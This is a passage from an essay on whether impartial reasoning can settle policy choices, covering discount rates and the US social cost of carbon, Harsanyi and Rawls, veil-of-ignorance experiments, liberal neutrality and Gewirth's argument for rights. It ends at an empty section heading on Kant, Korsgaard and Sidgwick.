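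An evaluator who wants to use the market rate must also decide which one. EPA's averages for the interest on ten-year US government bonds ranged from 1.55 to 2.80 percent, depending on the years it included and how it estimated the inflation investors expected. At those two rates, £1,000,000 a century from now is worth £215,000 or £63,000 today. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 also tells agencies to use 7 percent, its estimate of what private capital earns before tax, which lowers the present value to about £1,150. Many people borrow at far higher rates on credit cards or from payday lenders. *Towards a representative social cost of carbon* (2024) lists two published discount rates for Brazil, 4.36 and 11.90 percent.

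Facts would settle some of these differences. An unbiased reasoner would know what inflation investors expected and whether the fall in interest rates since the 1990s will last. The reasoner would still need a reason to base the weight given to future people on bond rates. Savers who buy a ten-year bond are mostly trading their own present spending for their own later spending. Future people cannot buy or sell in that market, and *We must discount, but how much?*, an article on the website Shaping Tomorrow's World, points out that the poor, who stand to suffer most from climate change, do not influence its rates either. Using the market rate assumes that the preferences of present savers, weighted by their wealth, are the right guide to what we owe people who come later. That assumption is a moral premise, though someone could defend it, for instance on the democratic ground that governments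 should follow their citizens' preferences.

A market rate also does not determine δ and η. With growth of 2 percent, a rate of 5.5 percent fits a δ of 1.5 percent and an η of 2, but it fits a δ of 0.1 percent and an η of 2.7 equally well. If growth then slowed to 1 percent, the first pair would give a rate of 3.5 percent and the second a rate of 2.8 percent.

### The American price of carbon

Since carbon dioxide warms the planet for centuries, the social cost of carbon is very sensitive to the discount rate. American agencies began using estimates of this cost after a court ruling in 2008, and policy has changed with each new president since 2017. The table gives the main estimates for a tonne emitted in 2020, the first two in 2018 dollars and the next two in 2020 dollars.

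| Estimate | Harm counted | Discount rate | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama administration | Worldwide | 3% | $50 |
| First Trump administration | United States only | 3% | $7 |
| Biden administration, 2021 | Worldwide | 3% | $51 |
| EPA, 2023 | Worldwide | 2% | $190 |
| Second Trump administration | None required | None | No official figure |

GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that the estimate fell from $50 to $7 because EPA stopped counting harm abroad, while using the same economic models as before. That change was a choice about standing and did not reflect new science. EPA also began reporting results at a 7 percent discount rate. Its estimates in a 2019 rule on power plants were $8 at 3 percent and $1 at 7 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The Institute for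 Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University, calculated that the two changes together removed about 98 percent of the expected damage from the estimate.

Science did contribute to the later rise. In *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022) started from the $44 that an earlier version of Nordhaus's model gives and replaced the model's parts one at a time. Newer climate and economic projections raised the figure to $59, and newer research on damage to health, farming and coasts raised it to $80. Lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 percent then raised it to $185. The rate change accounts for 74 percent of the dollar increase, partly because it came last, after the other changes had already raised the estimated damages. But it also had the largest proportional effect, multiplying the figure by 2.3, while each of the other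 steps multiplied it by less than 1.4. EPA's $190 is based on much of the same work.

The EPA lowered its central discount rate mainly because interest rates on government bonds had fallen. Anyone who already accepted that the discount rate should be based on bond rates therefore had a factual reason to raise the price of carbon. Someone who follows Stern would have wanted a low discount rate even before bond rates fell.

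A later study, *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus*, separates these influences more cleanly. Assuming the same damage from warming and a temperature rise that stops at 2 °C, it puts the cost of a tonne of CO2 at $1,200, $510 or $93 with a low, medium or high discount rate. Using Nordhaus's estimate of the damage instead divides each figure by a little more than three. So in this study the discount rate changes the cost by a factor of about 13, roughly four times the factor from a major scientific disagreement about the damage. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* describes the 2023 version of Nordhaus's model, which still puts the cost at only $66 if policies continue as they are.

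In January 2025 President Trump withdrew the working group's estimates. In May Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, issued a memo titled *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark 2025). He announced that the government no longer kept a uniform estimate and told agencies not to put a money value on emissions even where courts require them to count the tonnes. He gave uncertainty as the reason. Better evidence could settle some of the questions he listed, such as how far emissions change the climate and how fast economies will grow, but not "what appropriate discount rates to use".

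EPA has since repealed the rules that these estimates helped to justify. It ended most limits on carbon from power plants in the autumn of 2026 (GAO, *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*). In October, the administration announced that it would rescind the 2024 limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production, for which EPA had prepared its $190 estimate (Zycher 2026, *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*).

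### What experts recommend

If experts agreed on a discount rate, a government might adopt it. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed more than 200 economists who had published on the subject. The economists recommended long-term rates from 0 to 10 percent, with a mean of 2.27 percent and a median of 2 percent. More than three-quarters found 2 percent acceptable. Two later surveys that the EPA cites, by Howard and Sylvan and by Pindyck, also had medians of 2 percent.

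The economists agreed much less about the reasons. Their most common answer for δ was 0, but the median was 0.5 percent and the mean 1.1 percent. For η the most common answer was 1 and the mean was 1.35. Most did not follow Ramsey's formula when they recommended a rate. Drupp and colleagues treat δ and η as normative, and growth and interest rates as things to forecast. An economist's training is a reason to trust the forecasts, but it is much less clear why it gives special authority on how much future people count. Nesje, Freeman and colleagues have since put such questions to philosophers too.

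Someone who cannot choose between the rates could use the rule applied in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy*, which is to pick the option whose worst shortfall, compared with the best available choice, is smallest. In the coal example, choosing C would fall £19,900 short if 1.4 percent is the right rate, while choosing A would fall about £4,530 short if 5.5 percent is right, so the rule selects A. But an evaluator who considered only rates above 3.1 percent would have picked C, so somebody must first decide which rates deserve consideration.

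### A coin toss between equal claims

Uncertainty raises moral questions of its own, even when everyone knows the probabilities. In 1967 the American economist Peter Diamond described a government that can give an indivisible good to only one of two people with equal claims to it. Suppose the good is a dose of medicine, and Maya and Tom will each die without it. The government can give it to Maya or toss a fair coin.

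| | If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails | Chance of living |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Maya | Maya lives, Tom dies | Maya lives, Tom dies | Maya 100%, Tom 0% |
| Toss the coin | Maya lives, Tom dies | Tom lives, Maya dies | Maya 50%, Tom 50% |

Many people think the toss is better because it gives Tom a fair chance. Yet one person lives and one dies however the coin lands, and since their claims are equal, the outcome is equally good whether Maya or Tom lives. An evaluator who judges each possible outcome and then averages over the probabilities must therefore rank the two options equally. This follows from what decision theorists call the sure-thing principle: if one option is as good as another whatever happens, it is as good overall. Diamond accepted the principle for a person's own choices but rejected it for a society's.

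Economists distinguish between judging prospects (*ex ante*), before the uncertainty is resolved, and judging outcomes (*ex post*), after it is resolved (Mongin and Pivato 2018). The toss is more equal when judged by prospects. Defenders of judging by outcomes answer that Diamond's reasoning would never let the government hand over the medicine. If the coin lands heads, Tom again has no chance, so it would seem fairer to toss once more, and then again after that.

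Diamond's supporters can reply that Tom has already had his chance, and that a death after a fair toss differs from a death after a decision to favour somebody else. That reply seems right, but it changes the description of the outcomes. If "Tom dies after a fair toss" is a better outcome than "Tom dies without a chance", even an evaluator who looks only at outcomes will prefer the toss. Whether to count these as different outcomes depends on whether people are owed a fair chance, which cannot be determined from the coin's odds.

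Prospects and outcomes can also conflict when everybody wants to take a risk. Suppose two people each have £40,000 a year and can accept a coin toss that will leave one with £100,000 and the other with £18,000. If each person's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, the toss is as good for each of them as a guaranteed £42,400, so both prefer it. An evaluator who ranks the resulting incomes with an η of 2 would forbid it, because one person is sure to end up poor. *Inequality and Uncertainty* (2006), a law review article, examines this conflict between what everyone prefers in advance and the welfare that results. To resolve it, an evaluator must decide whether people's agreement to a risk makes the inequality that follows acceptable.

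### How much caution about disaster

An evaluator can accept the axioms behind expected utility and dislike risk a little, a lot or not at all. The risky version of policy B offers the poorest group an expected income of £16,000 each (£18,000 if it works and £10,000 if it fails), the same amount policy D would give them for certain. An evaluator who cares only about the poorest group's expected income would be indifferent between B and D, but one with any dislike of risk would choose D.

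Whether B is better than policy C, which guarantees the poorest £12,000, depends on how cautious we are. We can measure caution by applying the formula for inequality aversion to one group's possible incomes instead of different people's actual incomes. At a risk aversion of 2, B's gamble is worth as much to the poorest as a guaranteed £15,000, so B is better. At 10, it is worth about £11,600, so C is better. EPA notes that some economists think values between 2 and 10 are needed to match how people behave when they face risks. Its own estimates use values of η between 1.02 and 1.42 for both risk and time, and it admits that this probably understates the benefit of reducing climate risk.

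Even a precise measurement of how people behave would not be enough to determine how a government should treat risk. Someone who insures a house is deciding how much risk to bear personally, while a government that chooses B imposes a risk on the poorest group. There are also some disasters for which we can't infer people's attitudes from their individual choices. Suppose Maya and Tom each face a 50 percent chance of death, and the government can arrange either for them to live or die together or for exactly one of them to die. Each person's chance of living is the same in both cases, and so is the expected number of deaths, which is one. Someone who values equality of outcomes may prefer that they share the same fate, while someone who thinks it especially bad for a whole community to perish will prefer that one of them is sure to survive.

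## Whether impartiality is enough to pick a policy

An evaluator who knew every fact about policies B and D would still have to decide how much equality and caution are worth. Fairness between persons might be enough to decide this, since the unbiased reasoner already favours no one. If there were only one way to favour no one, the reasoner could choose a policy without any further view about what is good. Philosophers and economists have designed several thought experiments to work out what such a person would choose.

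### Spectators and observers

Adam Smith built a moral theory around an imagined impartial spectator. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he observed that a man who expected to lose his little finger tomorrow would not sleep tonight, but would sleep soundly after an earthquake killed a hundred million people in China whom he had never seen. Yet the same man would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing those people to save his finger. Smith thought people can look at their own conduct as a well-informed bystander would, and that such a bystander would clearly value the finger less than the lives.

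Imagining such a spectator corrects for selfishness but isn't enough to rank B and D. The spectator has the sympathies of an ordinary decent person, and would feel for the poorest, who have £2,000 a year less under D, and for everyone else, who have £4,000 a year less under B. Smith gave no formula for weighing one sympathy against another.

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth turned the spectator into a definition. On his view, to call a policy right is to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. A summary by EPFL, a Swiss university, lists the observer's six traits, which amount to the following:

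- omniscience about non-moral facts
- omnipercipience, the power to imagine vividly what everyone experiences
- disinterestedness, or having no personal stake
- dispassionateness, or freedom from emotions that would distort judgement
- consistency
- being a normal human being in all other respects

Firth limited the observer's omniscience to non-moral facts to avoid circular reasoning. If the observer already knew that D was right, its approval could not explain what makes D right.

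Firth's observer is much like the unbiased reasoner but has a better imagination. However, none of the six traits determines how much a loss to the rich matters compared with a gain to the poor. Two observers could imagine exactly what it is like to live on £16,000 or £86,000 a year and still react differently to B. Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, raised this objection to Firth in the 1950s. Firth could have required all ideal observers to react in the same way, but then he would have had to choose the reaction.

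### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, replaced the observer with someone who has a stake in the result but does not know what it is. To judge a society morally, a person should ask how good it would be to have an equal chance of being put in anyone's place. A rational chooser maximises expected utility, and with n people each place has a probability of 1/n, so

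value of a policy = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

This is the average utility of everyone in the society. The essay *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi's claim that the result follows "without any additional ethical postulates".

John Rawls used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but drew a different conclusion. He imagined people choosing principles for their society behind a veil of ignorance. As *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* describes it, they do not know their social status, race, gender, wealth, abilities, education or psychological dispositions. Rawls also assumed they did not know the probability of ending up in any particular position. He expected them to choose cautiously and make the worst position as good as possible. They would first guarantee everyone equal basic liberties. They would then allow social and economic inequalities only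 if these gave the greatest benefit to the least advantaged, a rule he called the difference principle. Rawls meant this rule for a society's basic institutions, so applying it to a single table of incomes is a simplification.

The next table shows the four policies from behind a veil, in thousands of pounds a year. The third column gives the guaranteed income that would be as good as an equal chance of being in each group, assuming that utility is the logarithm of income.

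| Policy | Average income | Guaranteed income of equal value | Income of the poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50.0 | 34.2 | 10 |
| B | 48.0 | 39.6 | 18 |
| C | 51.7 | 37.1 | 12 |
| D | 50.0 | 39.9 | 16 |

With these utilities, Harsanyi's rule selects D. Choosing for the worst-off selects B, and a risk-neutral chooser would select C, which has the highest average. (Risk aversion behind the veil has the same role as η in the social welfare function, so the same thresholds apply.) All three rules are impartial in the strict sense that swapping any two groups' incomes would not change how they rank the policies.

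These are not the only impartial rules. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel (1995), in *Moral Epistemology*, describes the dispute between utilitarians and followers of Immanuel Kant as one about the right way to count everyone equally. Utilitarians count each person's welfare equally towards a total, while Kantians give each person the same basic protections, which no total can override. Someone who thinks everyone has an equal right to keep what they have fairly earned may reject both B and D without favouring the rich, since everyone else has the same right. Nagel thinks no method free of moral content produces answers mechanically.

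### Playing safe or playing the odds

Rawls gave several reasons why people behind his veil would choose cautiously. They have no basis for estimating probabilities. They care little about what they might gain above a decent minimum, and some of the alternatives could leave them with lives they could not accept. They also choose only once, for their whole lives and for their descendants.

Harsanyi replied that nobody sensible lives by the rule of judging each option only by its worst possible result. Suppose a New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The worst possible result of going to Chicago is dying in a plane crash, so someone following the rule would stay in New York. Harsanyi also thought that people with no information about who they will be should treat every social position as equally likely.

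The rule seems strange in the example too. Suppose policy F gave everybody £18,100 a year. Compared with B, each of the poorest would gain £100, each person in the middle group would lose £21,900 and each of the richest would lose £67,900. Someone choosing for the worst-off would have to choose F. Rawls answered that he did not intend his principle for such abstract possibilities.

His argument is more persuasive when the worst position is intolerable. Living on £10,000 under A may well be intolerable. But if £16,000 under D is enough for a decent life, there is less reason to give up anything for the extra £2,000 under B. So the case for B over D depends partly on what counts as a decent minimum, and the veil does not help anyone decide that.

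Critics of Rawls say he gets his principles only by designing the choosers to want them. *Contractarian Constructivism* (1995) summarises the charge that he makes the choosers cautious and mutually self-interested, and has them care about goods such as income but not friendship. R. M. Hare complained that the people behind the veil were replicas of Rawls. According to *Cultural theory and political philosophy*, Rawls's principles result from pessimism and an aversion to risk and ambiguity, which the article classes as cognitive biases. But calling caution a bias requires a standard for how cautious people ought to be. Harsanyi needed such a standard too, since a chooser with different utilities would not have picked D.

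### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi had a second argument for adding up utilities, and it does not use a veil. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three conditions:

1. For each person, the ranking of prospects (including gambles) as better or worse for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility.
2. The ranking of prospects as better or worse overall obeys those axioms too.
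3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Harsanyi proved that anyone who accepts these conditions must rank prospects by a sum of individual utilities. To see why, suppose Maya has a utility of 10 and Tom has 0 in one outcome, and the reverse in another. A fair coin toss between these outcomes gives each of them an expected utility of 5. By the first condition, the toss is exactly as good for each of them as a guaranteed 5, so by the third, it is exactly as good overall as giving both 5 for certain.

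By the second condition, the toss's overall value is the average of the values of the two unequal outcomes. If the evaluator treats Maya and Tom alike, those outcomes are equally good, so each must be as good as the outcome in which both have 5, and only the total of 10 matters. If the evaluator does not treat them alike, similar reasoning leads to a weighted sum, in which Maya's utility might count twice as much as Tom's.

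This result is striking because its conditions seem unrelated to equality, yet they rule out caring about equality of utility for its own sake. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk credit Harsanyi with the first compelling argument for adding up people's utilities, which John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Hare had taken for granted.

But the second and third conditions are claims about what is better for a society. Diamond's coin toss counts against the second, and a gamble that everyone wants but that is sure to leave somebody poor counts against the third.

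Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark object to the way Harsanyi described his conclusion. His utility numbers come from rankings of gambles and may not measure how well off people are. Suppose well-being rises with the logarithm of income, but people compare risky jobs with a risk aversion of 2, which is more cautious than the logarithm implies. Their utility is then −1/income, and the sum of these utilities is highest under B, although total well-being is still highest under D. Harsanyi's argument would then support B rather than the policy that maximises well-being.

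Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "well-being" already had a precise scale. Before decision theory, people could say that one life was better than another, but the term may not have settled whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to use gambles to define a scale, and his dispute with Sen and Weymark is about what "well-being" means.

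Greaves may be right about what to call the quantity being added, but in the example the theorem leads to policy B whatever we call it. A more important question is whether people's willingness to gamble with their own incomes should determine how much the rich give up for the poor. Harsanyi's defenders can fairly point out that anyone who says no must reject at least one of the three conditions.

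Greaves accepts another objection, that the theorem does not establish equal weights, because people's rankings of gambles do not show how one person's gains compare with another's. Harsanyi held that whether the weights are objective depends on how much we know about individuals. The unbiased reasoner would know enough to compare Tom's gains with Maya's, but would need a further principle, such as Harsanyi's equal chance of being either of them, to count equal gains equally.

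### Choices behind a veil in the laboratory

Whether real people would choose as Harsanyi or Rawls expected is a factual question. In an early test, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, created conditions like those behind the veil to see whether people would agree unanimously on the difference principle. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer extended the work to students in Canada, the United States and Poland. Groups of five typically discussed four rules:

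- make the lowest income as high as possible
- make the average as high as possible
- make the average as high as possible above a guaranteed minimum
- make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between top and bottom

In most of the experiments, each student then received a randomly assigned income from a distribution that fitted the group's rule. (In others, the students earned their incomes by doing a task they had not known about when they chose.)

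Michelbach, Scott and colleagues (2003) report in *Doing Rawls Justice* that 78 percent of the groups that chose a rule chose the highest average above a guaranteed minimum. Of these 81 groups, ten chose the highest average with no guaranteed minimum, and one chose the highest minimum. Groups that had to be unanimous always reached agreement if they had no time limit.

That is impressive agreement, but the rule is incomplete until a group sets the minimum. The groups that set one chose an average of about $10,300 in Manitoba, $11,300 in Florida and $19,700 in Poland. Of the four policies, the rule selects C if the minimum is £11,000, D if it is £15,000 and B if it is £17,000.

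Michelbach and colleagues removed the participants' stake by asking 667 students in Texas to advise an imaginary society to which they did not belong. The students rated nine income distributions, with average incomes from $32,000 to $55,000, in which the richest fifth had between two and nine times as much as the poorest fifth. Their scores ran from −26 to +30, on a scale where −30 was the strongest preference for a higher average income and +30 was the strongest preference for equality. Most students weighed several principles, and a considerable minority followed Rawls's rule. White students tolerated more inequality when they read that incomes mostly reflected effort and ability, but students from ethnic minorities did not.

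Later experiments have not settled which rule people prefer. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* describes five online studies in which 2,508 participants gathered a harvest in groups with an AI assistant. Those who did not know how good their position would be were more likely than the others to want the assistant to help the worst-off instead of maximising the total harvest. According to Neuroscience News, university students in another experiment also put the worst-off ahead of reducing total harm. But *Decisions behind the veil* (2018) found wide support for utilitarianism, which took priority even over fair equality of opportunity.

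Researchers have also tested whether people treat a distribution as a gamble, as Harsanyi's device requires. *Economics of the community mechanism* describes an experiment by Kameda and colleagues in which people divided money among three strangers and also chose lotteries for themselves. Those who protected the worst-off stranger tended to choose safer lotteries than those who favoured the largest total. In *Biases in choices about fairness*, Michaelson (2015) found that several biases known from risky decisions also affect choices about fair shares.

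*Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) reached a different result. Participants faced two problems with identical odds for themselves. In one they chose an investment, and in the other they chose how to distribute wealth in a group without knowing their own place in it. They fell into distinct types in their preferences for equality or total wealth, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their type. If this holds up, some people's choices about distribution reflect more than their attitudes to risk.

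An experiment described by UniDistance, a Swiss distance-learning university, is the most direct evidence on whether impartiality produces agreement. When researchers prompted people to state their moral views behind a veil of ignorance, their choices became less selfish but more polarised. Self-interest had partly hidden the difference between those who valued equality and those who valued efficiency. Telling participants how their peers behaved did not bring their choices closer together.

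Even if every group in every country had chosen the same rule and the same minimum, the experiments would have shown only what people choose when they do not know their place. Anyone who concluded from this that the rule was just would also be assuming that such choices are a good guide to justice.

### Impartiality between values

Taylor and Bosworth go further and ask people to be impartial about their own values as well as their own interests. In public argument, their imagined "Good Bayesian Liberals" give no extra weight to either just because it is their own. These citizens also share a prior and trust one another's honesty, so by Aumann's theorem they agree on the facts.

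Taylor and Bosworth argue that these citizens could not go on disagreeing about policy. A manufacturer who gains from a tariff and a consumer who loses from it may privately want different things, but neither can offer "it benefits me" as a public reason. A libertarian and a socialist may keep their own views of what is morally best, but if both are seeking a fair compromise between the values people hold, they must agree on how much to redistribute. If they don't, at least one must be giving their own values extra weight.

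Taylor and Bosworth support this standard by quoting a 1987 essay by Nagel. Nagel argued that when we look at our convictions from outside, an appeal to their truth "must be seen merely as an appeal to our beliefs", unless we can justify them from a more impersonal standpoint. For example, a socialist may be certain that need matters more than property, but to a libertarian this certainty is only a fact about what the socialist believes.

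Someone who doesn't favour a value because it is their own may still favour it for other reasons. The socialist may want redistribution because poor people need money, which is a reason anyone could give. The libertarian can offer an equally impersonal reason, that people own what they earn. Each could be completely impartial and still think the other's reason weaker. To make them set these reasons aside, Taylor and Bosworth need a moral premise about how citizens may use political power. The premise, which they take from Rawls, is that citizens should justify policies to one another with reasons that all reasonable people can accept.

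The comparison with Aumann's theorem also has a weakness. When Anna learns Ben's estimate of a coin's bias, she gains evidence about the coin. But learning what the socialist values gives the libertarian evidence about the right policy only if there is a moral truth that both are trying to discover and the socialist has some ability to find it.

Deciding which compromise is fair requires another moral premise. Suppose three citizens set η at 0, 1 and 3, and so would choose C, D and B respectively. They agree to compromise and give nobody's number special treatment. If they use the middle value, 1, they get D. If they use the average, about 1.33, they get B. They could also draw lots, giving each of the three policies an equal chance. All these methods are impartial between the citizens, who could disagree about which is fairest even if nobody favoured their own values just because they held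 them.

Taylor and Bosworth acknowledge that readers may take their argument as a *reductio ad absurdum* of strict impartiality. If reasonable citizens can obviously disagree about redistribution, then a standard of impartiality that would forbid such disagreement must be too strict. On this reading, people may sometimes favour a value partly because it is theirs. But we can explain the disagreement without accepting that conclusion, since impartial people can disagree about how to weigh reasons and what makes a compromise fair.

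### Neutrality between views of the good

A state might instead try to stay out of the dispute. Many liberals have held that the state should be neutral between views of the good life. Joseph Heath's defence of cost-benefit analysis is based on this idea. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect.

A procedure is neutral if the state can justify it without appealing to moral values, or by appealing only to thin ones such as consistency and impartiality. Rawls did not claim that his own theory was neutral in this sense, because its principles of justice have moral content. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage on neutrality of aim, which means that the state does nothing "intended to favor or promote" one comprehensive doctrine over another. A comprehensive doctrine is a person's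 overall view of life and what is good or bad in it. Neutrality of effect would require policies not to make any such view more or less popular, which Rawls thought impracticable.

Suppose the government delivers policy D's gains to the poorest by funding nurseries, so that more parents can work. It aims to raise incomes and takes no position on how families should live. Despite this neutral aim, the policy's effect is not neutral, because it helps parents who want to work and does nothing for those who think a parent should stay at home. Over time, staying at home may become less common.

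The British-Israeli philosopher Joseph Raz, a critic of liberal neutrality, observed that neutrality can be a matter of degree. A government that funded only nurseries run by one church would be less neutral than one that funded all nurseries, and a government that also paid parents who stayed at home might be more neutral still. Complete neutrality may therefore be a useful aim even if it is impossible. But anyone judging which of two policies is more neutral has to choose a baseline. Compared with no payments at all, funding nurseries favours working parents. If the baseline is instead that everyone is entitled to equal support, giving nothing to parents who need nurseries may look biased.

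Recent writers on AI have tried to approximate neutrality in this way. Fisher and colleagues propose eight methods, such as presenting every reasonable view. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) recommends "maximum equal approval", which favors the answer that the largest equal share of each side would call a fair account of its view. Stray justifies this standard by the equal dignity of the people who hold the views.

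Stray's justification is moral, as most defences of neutrality are. Carroll (2006), in *On Scepticism, Neutrality and the Social Contract*, argues that liberals who defend neutrality by appealing to autonomy or equality may beg the question against everyone who does not already accept those values. Carroll therefore tries to find a defence with no moral premises, starting from scepticism about whether any view of the good is objectively valid.

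Scepticism about the good does not imply that the state should be neutral. Even if no view of the good is valid, a ruler could consistently promote whatever the ruler likes. Carroll tries to get from scepticism to neutrality through a bargain. He argues that rational people with different aims would refuse any agreement that left out neutrality, though the neutrality they would insist on concerns a policy's consequences, not its justification.

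He concedes that the bargaining might never settle, because groups could keep leaving one coalition for a better offer from another. Even if it did settle, the bargain would show what is prudent for these people to accept, given their aims and circumstances. That is useful to each of them, but calling the result the correct policy adds the premise that such a bargain is fair or binding.

### The egoist and the partisan

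The unbiased reasoner is impartial by definition, but someone who is not impartial could still know all the facts and make no errors of logic. For example, if three egoists, one from each group, care only about their own incomes, the poorest wants B, the one in the middle wants D and the richest wants C.

We might ask the richest egoist to choose as though she had an equal chance of being in any group. She can reply that she has no such chance, because she knows who she is. A veil of ignorance removes true information, which is an odd thing to demand of a reasoner who is supposed to know everything relevant. The demand rests on the idea that a person's own position should not affect their judgement of how a society treats people, which is a moral premise. Very many people accept this premise, but an egoist who rejects it has not overlooked any evidence.

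People often answer an egoist by asking, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" Nagel points out that this question can be either an invitation to recognise that what happens to other people matters in itself or an appeal to self-interest. The appeal to self-interest follows the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who identified morality with the rules that it is in everyone's interest for everyone to follow. Hobbes also saw that each person could still gain by breaking the rules while others kept them, so he wanted a ruler strong enough to enforce them. An egoist can accept the appeal to self-interest. All three egoists would vote for the Pareto improvement from A to C, but they would not agree on any choice between B, C and D.

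*Contractarian Constructivism* concedes that its requirement of impartiality is not neutral towards the egoist, but answers that egoism is a theory about what is rational, not about what is moral. Even if that is right, reclassifying egoism does not show that the egoist is mistaken. Henry Sidgwick, himself a utilitarian, doubted that reason could show this.

A partisan who puts her own country first is harder to dismiss as simply selfish, because she may make large sacrifices for it and can state a principle for everyone to follow: each person should give priority to their fellow citizens. If the richest group lives abroad, and a partisan and a cosmopolitan both go by total income, the partisan will choose D and the cosmopolitan will choose C. Both treat people equally in some sense, since the cosmopolitan gives every person the same weight and the partisan gives every person the same duty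 to their own country. The reasoner would need a view about what people owe to foreigners to decide which kind of equal treatment a policy should follow.

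## Whether reason can supply its own moral premises

The three egoists know every fact and make no logical errors, yet many philosophers have thought such people unreasonable. On this view, reason can do more than establish facts and check inferences. A good enough thinker who started with no moral premises would discover the true ones and could then use them to choose a policy.

### Gewirth's argument from action

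The American philosopher Alan Gewirth made one of the most detailed attempts to show this in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He argued that anyone who acts at all must accept, on pain of self-contradiction, that everyone has certain rights. Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021), a course handout, sets out his reasoning in numbered steps, which we can shorten to six. Imagine the richest egoist working through them:

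1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
2. I cannot achieve my purposes without freedom and well-being, so I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore have freedom and well-being.
4. Other people therefore ought not to take them from me, which means that I have a right to them.
5. I have this right simply because I am an agent, someone who acts for purposes.
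6. Every other agent therefore has the same right.

Step 1 requires very little. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, "good" here means only worth achieving by the agent's own standards, so even a burglar regards a burglary as good. Freedom means controlling one's own behaviour by unforced choice. Well-being has three levels. The basic level includes life, health, food and shelter. The next covers what keeps a person's abilities from shrinking, such as not being robbed or lied to. The highest, which Gewirth called additive well-being, covers what expands those abilities, including education and income.

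Gewirth defends step 4 by contradiction. If the egoist denied that other people ought to leave her freedom and well-being alone, she would have to accept that others may take these away, and therefore that it is permissible for her to be without them. But she already accepted in step 3 that she must have them.

His defence of step 5 is similar. Suppose she claimed the right only because she is rich. She would then have to say that she would lose the right if she lost her money. But she would still be an agent, and by step 4 every agent has to claim the right.

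If the argument works, it refutes egoism without assuming that the egoist cares about anyone else. Gewirth also thought it avoided the problem raised by Hume's law, because he derives what an agent must accept from judgements she already makes, rather than inferring rights from the fact that people need things. Strictly, his conclusion is that every rational agent must believe that all agents have rights, which leaves open whether they do. Gewirth thought this made no practical difference, since nobody could have a better reason to accept a principle than that rejecting it would be self-contradictory. That seems fair if every step of the argument holds.

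### The steps that critics reject

Regan (1999), in *Gewirth on Necessary Goods*, attacks step 2 with the example of Zeke, whose only purpose is to perform the rituals of the god Baal. Zeke needs to be free to worship Baal, but he has no use for the freedom to worship Marduk, just as someone who wants to paint a house blue does not need the freedom to paint it orange. If Baal cares only that certain bodies move in certain ways, Zeke may not even need to choose for himself, and would be content for the high priests to control him through electrodes in his brain. If agents only have to value the freedoms that serve their own purposes, they will claim different rights, and Gewirth cannot conclude that everyone has the same ones.

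Unlike Zeke, most people cannot be sure what they will want in ten years, so they have good reason to value general abilities. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) goes further and argues that prudence requires people to identify with the role of an agent in general. But a reasoner who knew every relevant fact would know their own future purposes, so they would not need general freedoms as insurance against a change of mind.

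Step 4 has attracted more criticism. Martin Golding objected that a self-interested amoralist does not use the language of rights. She claims neither that others ought to leave her alone nor that they may interfere, so she never contradicts herself. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth concedes that this objection would be conclusive if an agent could do without every kind of "ought", but argues that she cannot. If her life is in danger and only one action will save her, she will accept that she ought to take it. She must then accept that she ought to be free to take it, and therefore that others ought not to stop her.

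The last of these inferences is doubtful. A chess player who wants to win may be right to think "I ought to take the queen", but it does not follow that the opponent ought to allow it. The player's "ought" depends on the player's aim, which the opponent does not share. In the same way, the richest egoist can want people to leave her alone, and hire guards to make sure they do, without thinking that others ought not to rob her.

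The same problem affects step 6. If the egoist bases her claim on her own interests, consistency requires her to admit that the poorest egoist can make the same kind of claim based on his. But she need not act on his claim, just as chess players know that their opponents have as much reason to try to win and still try to beat them.

Beyleveld (2011), in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, defends Gewirth against critics of both steps. He imagines a person who treats other people's needs exactly as she treats her own. She would have to grant everyone rights to freedom and well-being, so Beyleveld infers that her attitude to her own needs must already amount to claiming a right. But her duty to respect those rights may come from her impartiality. If so, an egoist could have the same attitude to her own needs without claiming any right.

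Beyleveld also makes a more modest argument, which starts from the claim in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that all human beings are equal in dignity and rights. He argues that if the early steps of Gewirth's argument are sound, anyone who accepts that claim must interpret human rights as Gewirth's principle requires. This argument is easier to accept because it does not depend on the disputed steps, but it relies on the moral premise that people are equal in dignity.

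### Kant, Korsgaard and Sidgwick

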